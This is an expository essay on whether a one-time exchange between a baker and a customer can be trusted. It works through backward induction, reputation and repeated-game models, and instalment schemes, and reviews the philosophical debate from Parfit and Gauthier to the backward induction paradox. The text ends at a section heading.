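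Under backward induction, each player stops at every move. At the last move, the player gets 11 by stopping and 10 by passing. At the move before that, the other player gets 8 by stopping and would get only 7 by passing, and so on back to the start. The first player also stops immediately in every Nash equilibrium, because if play went any further, whoever passed last could do better by stopping.

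Rosenthal concluded that a player should treat the other's later moves as uncertain, like the weather, putting a probability on each and working backwards using average payoffs. He suggested that a player might not do what the theory says because she makes a mistake, finds a full analysis not worth the trouble, or has a different idea of what is rational. He also asked people to compare a sure sum with a gamble on another person's choice. The other person could either give the first player a million dollars and get one dollar himself, or leave both with nothing. Even when Rosenthal told people that the other person was very sensible, the sure sum they considered as good as the gamble was always less than a million dollars.

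To show what a little doubt can do, he assumed that both players expect mistakes to follow a simple rule. A player takes the better of two actions with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference between their average payoffs. At the last move *D* is 1, so the player stops with probability 0.9 and passes with probability 0.1. At the move before, stopping brings 8 and passing brings 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3. The gap has shrunk to 0.7, and the chance of a pass has risen to 22%. Continuing in this way, and doing the same for the loaves, gives:

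| Move | Chance of a pass in Rosenthal's game | Chance of a pass in the two-loaf exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 10% | 10% |
| Second from last | 22% | 18% |
| Third from last | 36% | 24% |
| Fourth from last | 54% | 30% |

Counting backward from the end of Rosenthal's game, passing is the better choice by the fourth move and becomes certain at still earlier moves. Rosenthal argued that similar doubts would keep most competitors out of the chain store's towns.

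The bakery game never reaches that point, however many loaves Mary wants. In the bakery game, a player who passes loses 1 if the other player stops and gains 1 if the other player passes, so passing is worthwhile only when the chance of the other player passing is above one half. But under this rule, players pass less than half the time when passing is not worthwhile. The chance starts at 10% and rises towards 50% but never reaches it. In the original game a pass brings the other player 3, so a one-third chance is enough.

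The result therefore depends on how much value each step of the exchange creates and on the rule for mistakes. Rosenthal admitted that his rule was hard to believe and that he had no general method for choosing the probabilities. Experimenters have since had people play centipede games for money, and philosophers have disputed whether backward induction makes sense once a player has passed.

### When nobody knows which day is the last

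Now suppose there is always a chance of another day. Let *d* be the weight Mary gives a payoff tomorrow relative to the same payoff today. It might be below 1 because she is impatient, or because Peter may close the shop or she may move away. Peter gives her a loaf each day until she fails to pay, and never gives her one again after that.

If Mary pays every day, she gets

1 + *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = 1/(1 − *d*).

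If she walks off today without paying, she gets 2 now and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good if 1/(1 − *d*) is at least 2. This is true when *d* is at least one half, meaning that she values a gain tomorrow at least half as much as the same gain today.

If Mary is perfectly patient and *d* is just the chance that dealings continue, then 1/(1 − *d*) is also the average number of days they will last, counting today. An average of two days is enough for honest trade, but a thousand days with a known end are not, because Mary must have enough future trade to lose every time she holds a loaf.

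The minimum *d* depends on the price. Suppose a loaf is worth *v* to Mary and costs her *P*. Paying every day brings her (*v* − *P*)/(1 − *d*) and leaving without paying brings her *v*, so *d* has to be at least *P*/*v*. For a loaf worth 2 that sells for 1.50, tomorrow must count at least three quarters as much as today. The minimum rises with the price because a customer who gets a poorer bargain has less to lose by being banned from the shop.

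Peter's threat to stop serving her is credible. Once he never gives and she would never pay, neither can gain by changing alone, so he loses nothing by carrying out the punishment. For the same reason, they could behave that way from the first day. Repetition without a known end makes honest trade possible, but never trading is also an equilibrium.

Players may not need an endless future to cooperate. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* considers games that end and finds that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough for cooperation. More generally, players can then come close to any outcome of a one-shot game that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Peter and Mary can each secure 0 alone, so these outcomes include exchanging a loaf for payment.

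### A firm's name

In *Corporate culture and economic theory*, the economist David Kreps (1990) asked what happens when the people who trade do not stay around. He wanted to explain in economic terms what people mean by a company's culture, an idea he had presented at a conference in Japan in 1984.

The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) present Kreps's trust game with the payoffs of the baker's exchange, (0,0), (−1,2) and (1,1). The roles are reversed, so the buyer has to trust first and the seller can then honour or abuse that trust. If the game repeats without end, the seller stays honest under the condition already derived, 1/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2.

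Kreps then let a new seller take over each period. Each seller buys the firm's name for a price *p*, trades under it once and sells it for the same price, unless he has abused a customer's trust, which makes the name worthless. In the bakery example, the firm could be a café called Mary's that buys its bread on credit and has a new owner every day. An owner who pays the baker ends the day with −*p* + 1 + *p* = 1, while one who doesn't ends with 2 − *p*. If the name sells for more than 1, even a one-day owner does better by paying.

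The baker can therefore trust people he will never see again, because they all have to pass on the same name. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, considers the chapter's more fundamental contribution to be the idea that the firm bears the reputation and a series of short-lived employers has an interest in preserving it. The firm has to be long-lived. If everyone knew which owner would be the last, that owner could not sell the name and would not pay for his bread. The baker would refuse to supply him, so he would not buy the name. The previous owner would then be unable to sell it and would not pay for his bread either.

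It can also be hard to tell whether someone has behaved well. Anyone can see whether Mary paid for a loaf, but an employer who promises fair treatment will face situations that nobody foresaw when the employee was hired, and people may disagree about what fairness required. On Itoh's reading, a corporate culture is a set of shared principles for judging such cases, and a reputation for fairness could not last without them.

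The *Kreps (1990)* notes also list objections. The name is valuable only because people expect it to be, and they could just as well expect abuse and never trust anyone. The name also doesn't become more trustworthy as owners honour it, so in this model a café that has paid for ten years is no more trustworthy than one that has paid for a week.

### A small chance that Mary is honest

Bakers can learn something from Mary's record only if they are unsure about her. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to the chain store game. In Trockel's simplified account, competitors think there is a small chance that the store profits from price wars even in the short run. An ordinary store then fights early competitors so that later ones will think it profits from price wars. Nearly all competitors stay out until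 close to the end of the game.

The same idea applies to trust. Suppose Mary will buy one loaf a day for *n* days, each from a new baker who can see whether she paid all the earlier ones. Peter is the baker on the first day. With probability *q*, Mary is honest and always pays. Otherwise she is ordinary, which means that she has her usual payoffs and wants the largest total over all the days. An honest Mary never defaults, so after one default every later baker knows that she is ordinary.

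**One day.** An ordinary Mary keeps her money, so *q* is also the chance that Peter gets paid. As in the single exchange, giving brings him 2*q* − 1 on average, and he gives if *q* is at least one half. (At exactly one half he is indifferent, and the derivation assumes that he then gives.)

With two days, an ordinary Mary who walks off on the first day gets 2, and the second baker gives her nothing. If she pays, she gets 1 on the first day and, if the second baker gives, another 2 on the second, because she will not pay him. Let *x* be the probability that he gives. Paying brings her 1 + 2*x* on average, so she is willing to pay if *x* is at least one half. The second baker is in the one-day situation, so he gives if he thinks she is at least 50% likely to be honest.

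If *q* is above one half, the second baker will give as long as he learns nothing bad about Mary. An ordinary Mary gets 3 by paying on the first day and 2 by not paying, so she pays, and Peter is certain to get his money.

If *q* is below one half, an ordinary Mary can't follow a definite plan to pay on the first day, or a definite plan not to. If she were sure to pay, honest and ordinary customers would behave alike, so the second baker would still think her less than 50% likely to be honest. He would refuse to give to her, and she would have gained nothing by paying. If she were sure not to pay, any customer who did pay would have to be honest. The second baker would then give to a customer who had paid, so an ordinary Mary could get 3 by paying.

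So she pays with some probability *r* between 0 and 1. For her to be willing to leave this to chance, paying and not paying must bring her the same amount, which requires *x* to be one half. The second baker must then be indifferent as well, so he must think her exactly 50% likely to be honest after seeing her pay. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, this means

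*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*] = ½, which gives *r* = *q*/(1 − *q*).

The denominator, 2*q*, is the total probability that Peter gets paid. He gives if this probability is at least one half, so *q* has to be at least one quarter.

Suppose *q* is 0.3. With only one day to trade, Peter would keep his loaf. With two, an ordinary Mary pays him three times in seven. Including the honest customers, he has a 60% chance of payment and an average gain of 0.2. If she pays, the second baker raises his estimate of the chance that she is honest from 30% to 50%, and he gives her a loaf half the time.

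Each extra day halves the chance of honesty that Peter needs in order to give. With three days, her payment on the first day has to raise the next baker's estimate that she is honest to one quarter, the minimum at which that baker will give. The total chance that she pays on the first day is then 4*q*, so Peter gives if *q* is at least one eighth. With *n* days, he gives if *q* is at least (½)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten days.

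An ordinary Mary risks her reputation only near the end. If bakers think there is a 1% chance that she is honest and she will trade for 100 days, she gets and pays for a loaf on each of the first 93. On day 94 she starts paying only some of the time. From day 95, a baker gives her a loaf half the time as long as her record is clean, and once one baker has refused, every later baker refuses too. They refuse because too few days remain, even though her record is still clean.

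### Doubts about the other player

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies the corresponding problem for two players who meet repeatedly and choose at the same time. One player thinks there is a small chance δ that the other can only play *tit for tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous choice. If the other player is in fact rational, he has a reason to imitate tit for tat, because if he is ever first to defect, both players will know that he is rational and will defect from then on.

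The number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that depends on δ and the payoffs, and not on the length of the game. Let mutual cooperation bring each player 1, mutual defection 0, defecting against a cooperator *a*, and cooperating against a defector *b*. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for the players, both cooperate whenever more than

1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ

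rounds remain. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and a 1% chance of tit for tat, that is 703 rounds. The limit is a loose one. With the same payoffs and an opponent who certainly plays tit for tat, the formula gives 10, when a player should really defect only in the last round.

Cooperation is possible even when nobody doubts that the player is rational. If his opponent knows he is rational but he is not sure that she knows, he may imitate tit for tat in the hope of fooling her. She does best to act as though he has succeeded, since she gains from the cooperation too. Kreps and colleagues show that adding further layers of uncertainty does not change the result, as when she knows he is rational and he knows that she knows, but she is not sure that he knows this. Cooperation breaks down from the start only if the player's rationality is common knowledge.

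Cooperation in the bakery also requires less doubt than in their game. The baker wants to give whenever he expects to be paid, so doubt about Mary alone is enough. When they replaced tit for tat with a chance that a player enjoys mutual cooperation, doubt about one player did not sustain cooperation. The other player would still defect in the last round whatever he believed, and cooperation unravelled from there. Each player had to be unsure about the other, and even then cooperation was only one of the possible equilibria.

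In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in experiments and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. They used a simultaneous game, so their result applies only indirectly to a customer with a loaf.

In the calculation, every baker sees Mary's full record without effort or expense. In a large town, somebody would have to collect reports of unpaid bills, check them and pass them on. Milgrom, North and Weingast ask more generally why merchants set up formal institutions if reputation can keep trade honest. One plausible reason is that keeping and spreading records takes work and money, and Mary's reputation is no use to her if the next baker has never heard of her.

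### Exchange in instalments

Peter and Mary might also try to reduce the risk within a single sale. He could cut the loaf into ten slices and wait for payment after each one. The loaf costs him 1 to bake, is worth 2 to her and sells for 1.50, so each slice costs him 0.10, is worth 0.20 to her and sells for 0.15.

Smaller steps alone do not help. Once Mary has the tenth and last slice, she gains nothing by paying the 0.15 she owes, so she keeps it. Peter therefore does not hand over the tenth slice. Mary then has no reason to pay for the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier slice, so nothing is traded. Peter now risks only 0.10 instead of 1, but the result would be the same with a thousand slices, because backward induction depends on which payoff is larger, not on the size of the difference.

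The result changes if Mary loses something by breaking off. She might be embarrassed, or have to find another baker. Suppose this loss amounts to 0.20. That is too little to make her pay 1.50 for a whole loaf, but more than the 0.15 she owes for the last slice, so she pays for it. Peter therefore hands it over, and the same reasoning now applies to every earlier slice. If the instalments are equal, at least eight are needed, because eight payments are just under 0.19 each, while seven would be about 0.21 each, which is more than Mary loses by breaking off.

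Unequal instalments can do better. Before the end, a customer who breaks off also gives up her gain on the rest of the loaf, so she can safely owe more. Five instalments are enough if the last ones shrink:

| Payment due | Gain still to come | Cost of breaking off | What she loses by not paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
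| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.19 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every payment is smaller than what the buyer would lose by keeping the money. Four instalments could not cover the price, because the largest safe payments add up to only about 1.30.

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, developed this method for software agents that trade for their owners. They worked out the largest delivery or payment that is safe at each point, and gave a fast procedure for ordering the parts when the value of each does not depend on the others. In *eMediator*, Sandholm explains that such agents need the method because a shopping agent can disappear when someone ends its process, and the other side cannot sue without knowing whom it represented. Intermediaries could hold the money until the goods arrived, but at the time they charged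 about 5% of the price.

The buyer and the seller each tell Sandholm's planning program how much gain they would forgo to avoid damage to their reputation. This figure corresponds to the 0.20 in the example. The program then looks for the schedule with the fewest instalments that neither side would want to abandon, and reports if there is none. The method suits goods that are easy to divide, such as information or computing time. It is less useful for a car, because the buyer may get little of its value until he has the last part.

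### Evidence from repeated trust games

Reputation can protect a baker only if bakers pay attention to it. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (2026) combines 404 estimates from 68 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, in which people met the same partner or partners several times. How often the partner repaid trust had by far the largest influence on what participants learned, with a coefficient of 3.0. Information given beforehand could affect how much they learned only if it concerned the partner's trustworthiness or morals. In studies that varied whether the partner belonged to the participant's own group, people learned from the partner's conduct regardless of group.

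These results support the reputation models' account of Peter, since people in his position do revise their trust when they see how a partner behaves. The analysis covers how the person who trusts learns, so it does not establish why a partner repays. Someone who repays from habit would build the same record as someone who is protecting her reputation.

### One loaf and no future

None of these repairs gives an ordinary Mary a reason to pay if she will trade only once and loses nothing by walking off. With no future trade, *d* is 0, and she compares 1 with 2 as before. An owner who cannot resell the café's name has no resale price to protect. Instalments fail because she gains by keeping the last payment, however small, and loses nothing by doing so.

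In a single exchange, doubt about Mary affects only Peter's decision. He may give her a loaf if he thinks she is at least 50% likely to be honest by nature, or likely enough to pay by mistake. If she is an ordinary customer who makes no mistakes, she still takes the loaf without paying.

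## Whether it can be rational to keep the promise (1984–1998)

In a single exchange Mary ends with 0, while a customer Peter could rely on would end with 1. Starting in the 1980s, several philosophers asked whether reasoning that leaves Mary without bread can be correct. They let her promise to pay, and most assumed that Peter can at least sometimes tell whether she means it, an ability the game tree does not include.

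### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known version comes from Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a great reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He is a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can see this too, and leaves him there for the night.

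The driver is in Peter's position and the stranded man is in Mary's. Deciding to pay would get the man home, but Parfit argued that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man can therefore decide to pay only if he already believes that he sometimes acts against his own interests.

Parfit was examining the theory that each person's rational aim is for his own life to go as well as possible. On this theory, the man should make himself trustworthy if he can, because that will get him home, but he acts irrationally if he pays once he is there. Parfit called this "rational irrationality" and denied that it was an objection to the theory.

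He supported this with a story about a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but what the man does while drugged is still irrational. So it can be rational to acquire a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, even if it is not rational to act on it. Likewise, Mary should make herself honest before she goes to the bakery, but she would be making a mistake each time she paid.

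### Constrained maximisation

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier thought that paying was rational as well. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what will bring her the most. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate with her, even when she could gain by cheating them. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, being disposed to cooperate with such people brings a person the highest utility she can in practice get from them, so it is rational to acquire this disposition and, once she has it, to act on it.

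In the bakery, if Peter can see Mary's disposition, she gets 1 if she is constrained and 0 if she is straightforward. The constrained disposition is therefore the rational one. Gauthier adds that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. So Peter gives Mary the loaf, and she acts rationally when she pays him.

Honesty can be better for Mary even if Peter sometimes misreads her. Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that they can't always hide their intentions. Suppose Peter always recognises an honest customer and spots a cheat with probability *q*. Mary gets 1 if she is honest. If she intends to cheat, she gets 2 when Peter misses it and 0 when he spots it, which is 2(1 − *q*) on average. Honesty therefore brings her more if *q* is above one half.

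The price matters here, as it did in repeated trade. Suppose a loaf is worth *v* to Mary and sells for *P*, and Peter catches a cheat with probability *q*. Mary gains *v* − *P* if she is honest and *v*(1 − *q*) on average if she cheats, so honesty is better for her only if *q* is above *P*/*v*. For a loaf worth 2 that sells for 1.50, Peter has to catch more than three cheats in four.

The seller may also misjudge honest customers and turn them away. An honest Mary then gets a payoff of 1 only when he believes her, and honesty is better for her only if he is more than twice as likely to serve an honest customer as a cheat.

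| Chance that an honest customer gets a loaf | Chance that a cheat gets a loaf | Average for honesty | Average for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 60% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row Peter can't tell the two apart, and a cheat does twice as well as an honest woman.

Even in the first row, Peter also needs at least 29 honest customers in every 100. If only 20 are honest, he serves those 20 and 32 of the 80 cheats, and he loses more than he gains. He would do better to serve nobody, and then Mary would gain nothing by being honest. On Gauthier's argument, therefore, Mary has a reason to become honest only in a town where a fair number of people already are.

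A person does best by looking honest and cheating, which yields a payoff of 2 every time. Gauthier's argument at first depended on people being unable to do this. He later gave up that claim and suggested that being able to promise sincerely brings more benefit than loss. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, asked what this ability is worth to someone who could get away with an insincere promise. If Mary can reliably fool Peter, the ability seems to be worth less to her than the price of the bread.

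### A useful disposition and a costly act

Parfit's main objection applies even if Mary cannot fool anyone. She gets the loaf because Peter sees, before he gives it to her, that she is disposed to pay. The payment comes afterwards and gets her nothing. Parfit described acts of this kind as "merely the unwelcome side-effects" of a policy that is good for the person who adopts it.

Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. To test this, Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a careless moment, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's principle implies that the islander should keep the coconut and die.

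Gauthier once accepted that conclusion. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better, and the islander no longer has reason to believe this. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the islander's life. In this version the disposition has been good for him on the whole, so under the revised principle he should still die for the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

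Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting. The islander may then hand over the coconut. But the revised principle no longer gives Mary a reason to pay, because once she has the loaf, she would be better off losing her honesty for just long enough to leave the shop.

Gauthier also argued that a theory is defective if people who follow it do worse because they are rational. Parfit answered that any theory has to allow that irrational people can be rewarded. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that these beliefs could be profitable and still false. So even if Mary would profit from believing that she ought to pay, that is no evidence that the belief is true.

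These cases are convincing counterexamples to the general rule that if a disposition is good to have, every act it leads to is rational. But promises may still differ from threats and drugs in a way that matters, and Gauthier came to think that they do.

### Sincere assurances

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) returned to Hume's two farmers. His narrator is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he need not worry about next year's harvest or his reputation. He wants his neighbour's help and can get it only by sincerely assuring the neighbour that he will help in return.

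1. To assure Peter sincerely, Mary must intend to pay and believe that she will.
2. If she is rational and knows it, she cannot believe this while also thinking that she will have better reason not to pay.
3. She could give a sincere assurance and later break it, but she cannot choose those two things together as a single plan.
4. The plans she can choose are to give the assurance and pay, which brings 1, and to give no assurance, which brings 0.
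5. The rational way to deliberate is the one that makes her life go best, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it selects. Deliberating in this way, she pays.

Gauthier argued that Mary should keep her promise only if doing so leaves her no worse off than never having made it. In his example, a buyer offers $100 for something and realises, once she has it, that the owner would have sold it for $50. Even though the seller can neither make her pay nor damage her reputation, she should pay if the thing is worth $100 to her. If she felt free to back out of any offer that later seemed too high, a seller who knew this would not deal with her. But if Mary promised 1.50 for a loaf that turned out to be worth only 1 to her, paying would leave her worse off than never having promised, so Gauthier would consider the promise foolish and let her break it.

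Most threats fail the same test. If the newcomer enters despite the established firm's threat of a price war, fighting brings the firm 0, whereas it would have had 1 if it had made no threat and accepted the newcomer. A person has to carry out a threat only when it has failed, whereas she has to carry out an assurance when it has succeeded, and she is still better off than if she had never given it. On this account a rational person can sincerely promise but cannot sincerely threaten, which went against Gauthier's own earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

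Gauthier applied the account to the *toxin puzzle*, which Gregory Kavka had published in 1983. A rich man who is good at reading intentions will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if she then intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. Kavka thought it would be irrational for her to drink, but Gauthier thought she should. He argued that she would gladly spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that were the only way to get the money, and that making up her mind to drink is a less unpleasant way to get it. Kavka's supporters can agree that making up her mind would be worth a million dollars and still deny that she has any reason to drink in the morning.

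Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about what makes a single act rational. Parfit's side holds that the rational act is the one with the best remaining consequences, however the person arrives at it, just as a belief is true or false however a person arrives at it. Gauthier held instead that an act is rational if good deliberation leads to it, and that deliberation is good if using it makes one's life go well. He conceded that the opposing view is formally consistent, but argued for his own on the ground that a person who follows it can get the bread without having to work around her own rationality.

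Gauthier's test can rule out good bargains that involve risk. Suppose a carrier brings Mary's bread and loses one loaf in ten, and Peter will send a loaf only if she promises to pay 1.50 whether or not it arrives. A loaf is worth 2 to her, so the deal brings her 0.30 on average. But if the loaf is lost, paying leaves her worse off than if she had never promised. By Gauthier's test she should not pay then, so she can't sincerely promise now, and she loses the bargain. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that assurances involving risk face the same difficulty that Gauthier had noticed with threats. She explores a possible repair, counting a chance of a benefit as a benefit in itself. Mary would then owe Peter for the nine-in-ten chance he gave her. In the ordinary bakery Mary doesn't need the repair, because she has the loaf before she has to pay.

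### Resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the American philosopher Edward McClennen traced the mistake to an assumption about plans. He illustrated the problem with Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens and expects to want to stop when he hears them. A *myopic* chooser plans to sail past and then stops. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees this and has his crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser decides to sail past and then does so, because that was his plan. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), McClennen pointed out that binding people through enforcement uses up resources, requires surveillance and takes away freedom, and that even then people follow the rules only some of the time.

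McClennen rejects *separability*, which requires a person at any point in a plan to choose as she would if she faced the same options with no history behind them. If Mary woke up with a loaf in her hands and could leave a coin or not, she would keep the coin. Separability requires her to do the same after promising to pay, because her remaining options and payoffs are identical. McClennen showed that separability, together with the principle that people choose by consequences, leads to backward induction. He kept the second principle but applied it to whole plans. Mary picks the best plan that she and Peter can carry out, in which he gives the loaf and she pays, and she does her part when the time comes.

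Once Mary has the loaf, why should she care what she resolved earlier? According to McClennen, as Piper reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the later self has an incentive to keep the resolution where resolute choice gives the best result for the person as a whole. That is persuasive for Ulysses, whose wishes change on the way, but Mary's wishes do not change. She wanted a free loaf most from the beginning, and paying is part of her best plan only because Peter responds to what he expects her to do.

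The argument therefore has to cover two people as well as one person at two times. McClennen extends it in that direction in *Rethinking rational cooperation*, and his 1993 paper defends the extension for ideal conditions in which everyone's rationality is common knowledge. If rationality includes resoluteness, Peter would then know that Mary will pay because he knows that she is rational, and he would not need to study her face. Uzan-Milofsky (2009), in *Shall We Be Resolute?*, questions both Gauthier and McClennen on whether people can adopt a new way of deliberating because they would gain from it.

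### Reasoning as "we"

The British philosopher Martin Hollis used a longer story in *Trust within Reason* (1998). Adam and Eve are walking a trail with six places to stop, and they take turns deciding whether to stop or go on. Each stop has two numbers, which measure how much Adam and Eve would each like to end the walk there, including any pleasure they take in pleasing each other.

| Stop | Who can end the walk there | Adam | Eve |
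|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adam | 1 | 0 |
| B | Eve | 0 | 2 |
| C | Adam | 3 | 1 |
| D | Eve | 2 | 4 |
| E | Adam | 5 | 3 |
| F | end of the trail | 4 | 5 |

Adam would stop at E, so Eve would stop at D, and so on back to A, where Adam ends the walk. Both would be better off at C, D, E or F than at A. The first three places match the baker's exchange with different numbers, since Adam ranks them as Peter ranks the three endings and Eve ranks them as Mary does. If Adam and Eve promise at the start to walk to the end, each has a reason to break that promise, by the same reasoning.

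Hollis concluded that trust needs a more social idea of reason. As long as Eve asks only what is best for her given what Adam will do, she cannot give him a reason to continue. He wanted people to be able to reason as members of a group who owe one another something in return for help, and so to ask what *we* should do.

*Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden, 2014) develops an idea of this kind using the example of a baker, Peter, and a customer, Mary. People who use *team reasoning* look for a combination of actions that serves their common interests, and each do their part in it. If Peter hands over the goods and Mary pays, both are better off than if they hadn't traded, but if she doesn't pay, only she is better off. So she pays as her part of what they are doing together. Sugden adds that running out of a real shop without paying is usually a bad idea,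 since the customer may get caught and the baker won't serve her again. Even there, he argues, she can pay with the intention that both of them benefit.

His version depends on reading the payoffs as each person's own interests, so that the idea of a player choosing a lower payoff makes sense. On the standard reading, Mary's payoffs already include any wish to do her share, and she still prefers to walk off.

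### Changing what Mary wants

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's theories, early and late, lead back to the standard prediction. Gauthier changes how Mary deliberates but not what she desires. Before Peter decides, her desires favour intending to pay. After he has handed over the loaf, the same desires favour keeping the money, so she changes her intention. Peter foresees the change and gives nothing. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

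In his own theory Mary has to change her aims. Before she goes in, she can see that caring more about keeping her word than about her coin would get her a loaf, so the change is worth making by her original desires. After the change she would rather pay than walk off, so she pays. She doesn't switch back, because that would be a loss by her new desires. At every stage she does what she most wants at the time.

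A hypnotist or a pill could bring about the change in desires, but MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational person would need neither. Such a person comes to want an action when she sees that it leads to something she wants, and she changes her beliefs when she sees new evidence. He thinks that her desires would change just as directly when she saw that new ones would be useful. This is the hardest part of the theory to accept. Parfit had noted that a sick man who pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy must also forget having done so, or the belief will not last. Desires may be easier to change than beliefs, since a desire cannot be false, but people often know that wanting something would be useful and still do not want it.

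MacIntosh also expects many philosophers to call such a change bad faith. He replies that theories which forbid it contradict themselves. Suppose Mary could hire a hypnotist to make her intend to pay. A theory that requires her to do whatever serves her aims, and also forbids her ever to acquire an intention to act against them, implies both that she ought to hire him and that she ought not to. Parfit's 1984 position avoids the contradiction because he did not treat "irrational" as meaning "forbidden". On his view, Mary should hire the hypnotist even though her later payment will be irrational.

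A leader who most wants to prevent deaths may be able to deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. MacIntosh holds that the leader should then come to prefer retaliating if attacked, and should retaliate, even though this would only add to the deaths. Gauthier came to reject this consequence of the theory.

MacIntosh's theory leaves the standard reasoning about the last move in the bakery intact. Mary pays because her payoffs have changed, and MacIntosh argues that her original payoffs gave her a reason to change them. Peter must still be able to see this change.

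### One decision in two places

Later writers on decision theory have treated the hitchhiker as a problem about prediction. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes the traveller as following an algorithm, a fixed procedure for reaching decisions. The procedure's output in the city determines both whether he pays and what the driver predicts in the desert. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people according to a choice they have not yet made, except that the driver has ordinary reasons for what she does.

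On this account, the traveller makes a single decision that takes effect in both the desert and the city, rather than having a useful disposition that later leads him into a costly act. Mary can reason the same way with the loaf in her hands only if she gives up counterfactual independence.

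## The dispute over whether the reasoning is consistent (1987–2026)

In the reputation models, trade becomes possible because the bakers doubt from the start that Mary is ordinary. In the late 1980s several philosophers and economists argued that backward induction has a problem even if nobody starts with any doubt. Suppose Peter and Mary can trade one loaf today and another tomorrow. Backward induction predicts that Mary would not pay for the first loaf, and the problem is what Peter should think of her if she does.

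### A payment that nobody expected

If Peter decides that Mary is honest, or that she is confused about what is good for her, he might expect her to pay again. Giving her the second loaf leaves him with 2 if she pays and 0 if she does not, while refusing leaves him with 1. So he gives it if he thinks she is more than 50% likely to pay.

Suppose Mary is in fact rational, has her usual payoffs and foresees this. She gets 2 by keeping her money on the first day. Paying gets her 1 if Peter then refuses her the second loaf and 3 if he gives it to her, because she will not pay for that one. So she should pay for the first loaf if she thinks this is more than 50% likely to make him give her the second. Yet backward induction implied that a rational Mary would not pay for the first loaf. Game theorists call this the *backward induction paradox*.

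Mary may wonder about Peter as she did in the bun example, since he was not supposed to give her the first loaf.

How much doubt is needed depends on the payoffs. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) uses a three-move centipede game structured like the two-loaf exchange, starting when Mary has the first loaf. *Modern and Postmodern Challenges to Game Theory* (Varoufakis, 1993) gives a more extreme example. Player A can end the game at once with payoffs of (1,0). If A passes, B can end it at (0,30). If B also passes, A can end it at (50,29) or let it run to (40,40). By passing on the first move, A risks only 1 for a chance of 50, and B then risks only 1 for a chance to gain 10.

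| Game | Doubt needed for the second player to pass | Chance of that pass needed for the first player to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two-loaf exchange, from Mary's first choice | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Asheim and Brunnschweiler | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Varoufakis | 1/11 | 1/50 |

The middle column gives how likely the second player must think it that the first will pass again at the last move.

The critics' reasoning also becomes unstable if the players carry it one step further. If Peter realises that a rational Mary has this reason to pay, he no longer takes her payment as a sign of honesty or confusion, so he expects her to keep her money tomorrow and refuses her the second loaf. But then she has no reason to pay today, and a payment would be a surprise again. Varoufakis's player A considers this possibility and replies that she need not convince B that she is irrational, because a doubt of one in eleven is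 enough. Mary needs Peter to have a much larger doubt, so her plan is less promising. The paradox therefore challenges the claim that the players' rationality alone prevents them from trading, but it does not establish that rational people would trade.

### A contradiction or a gap

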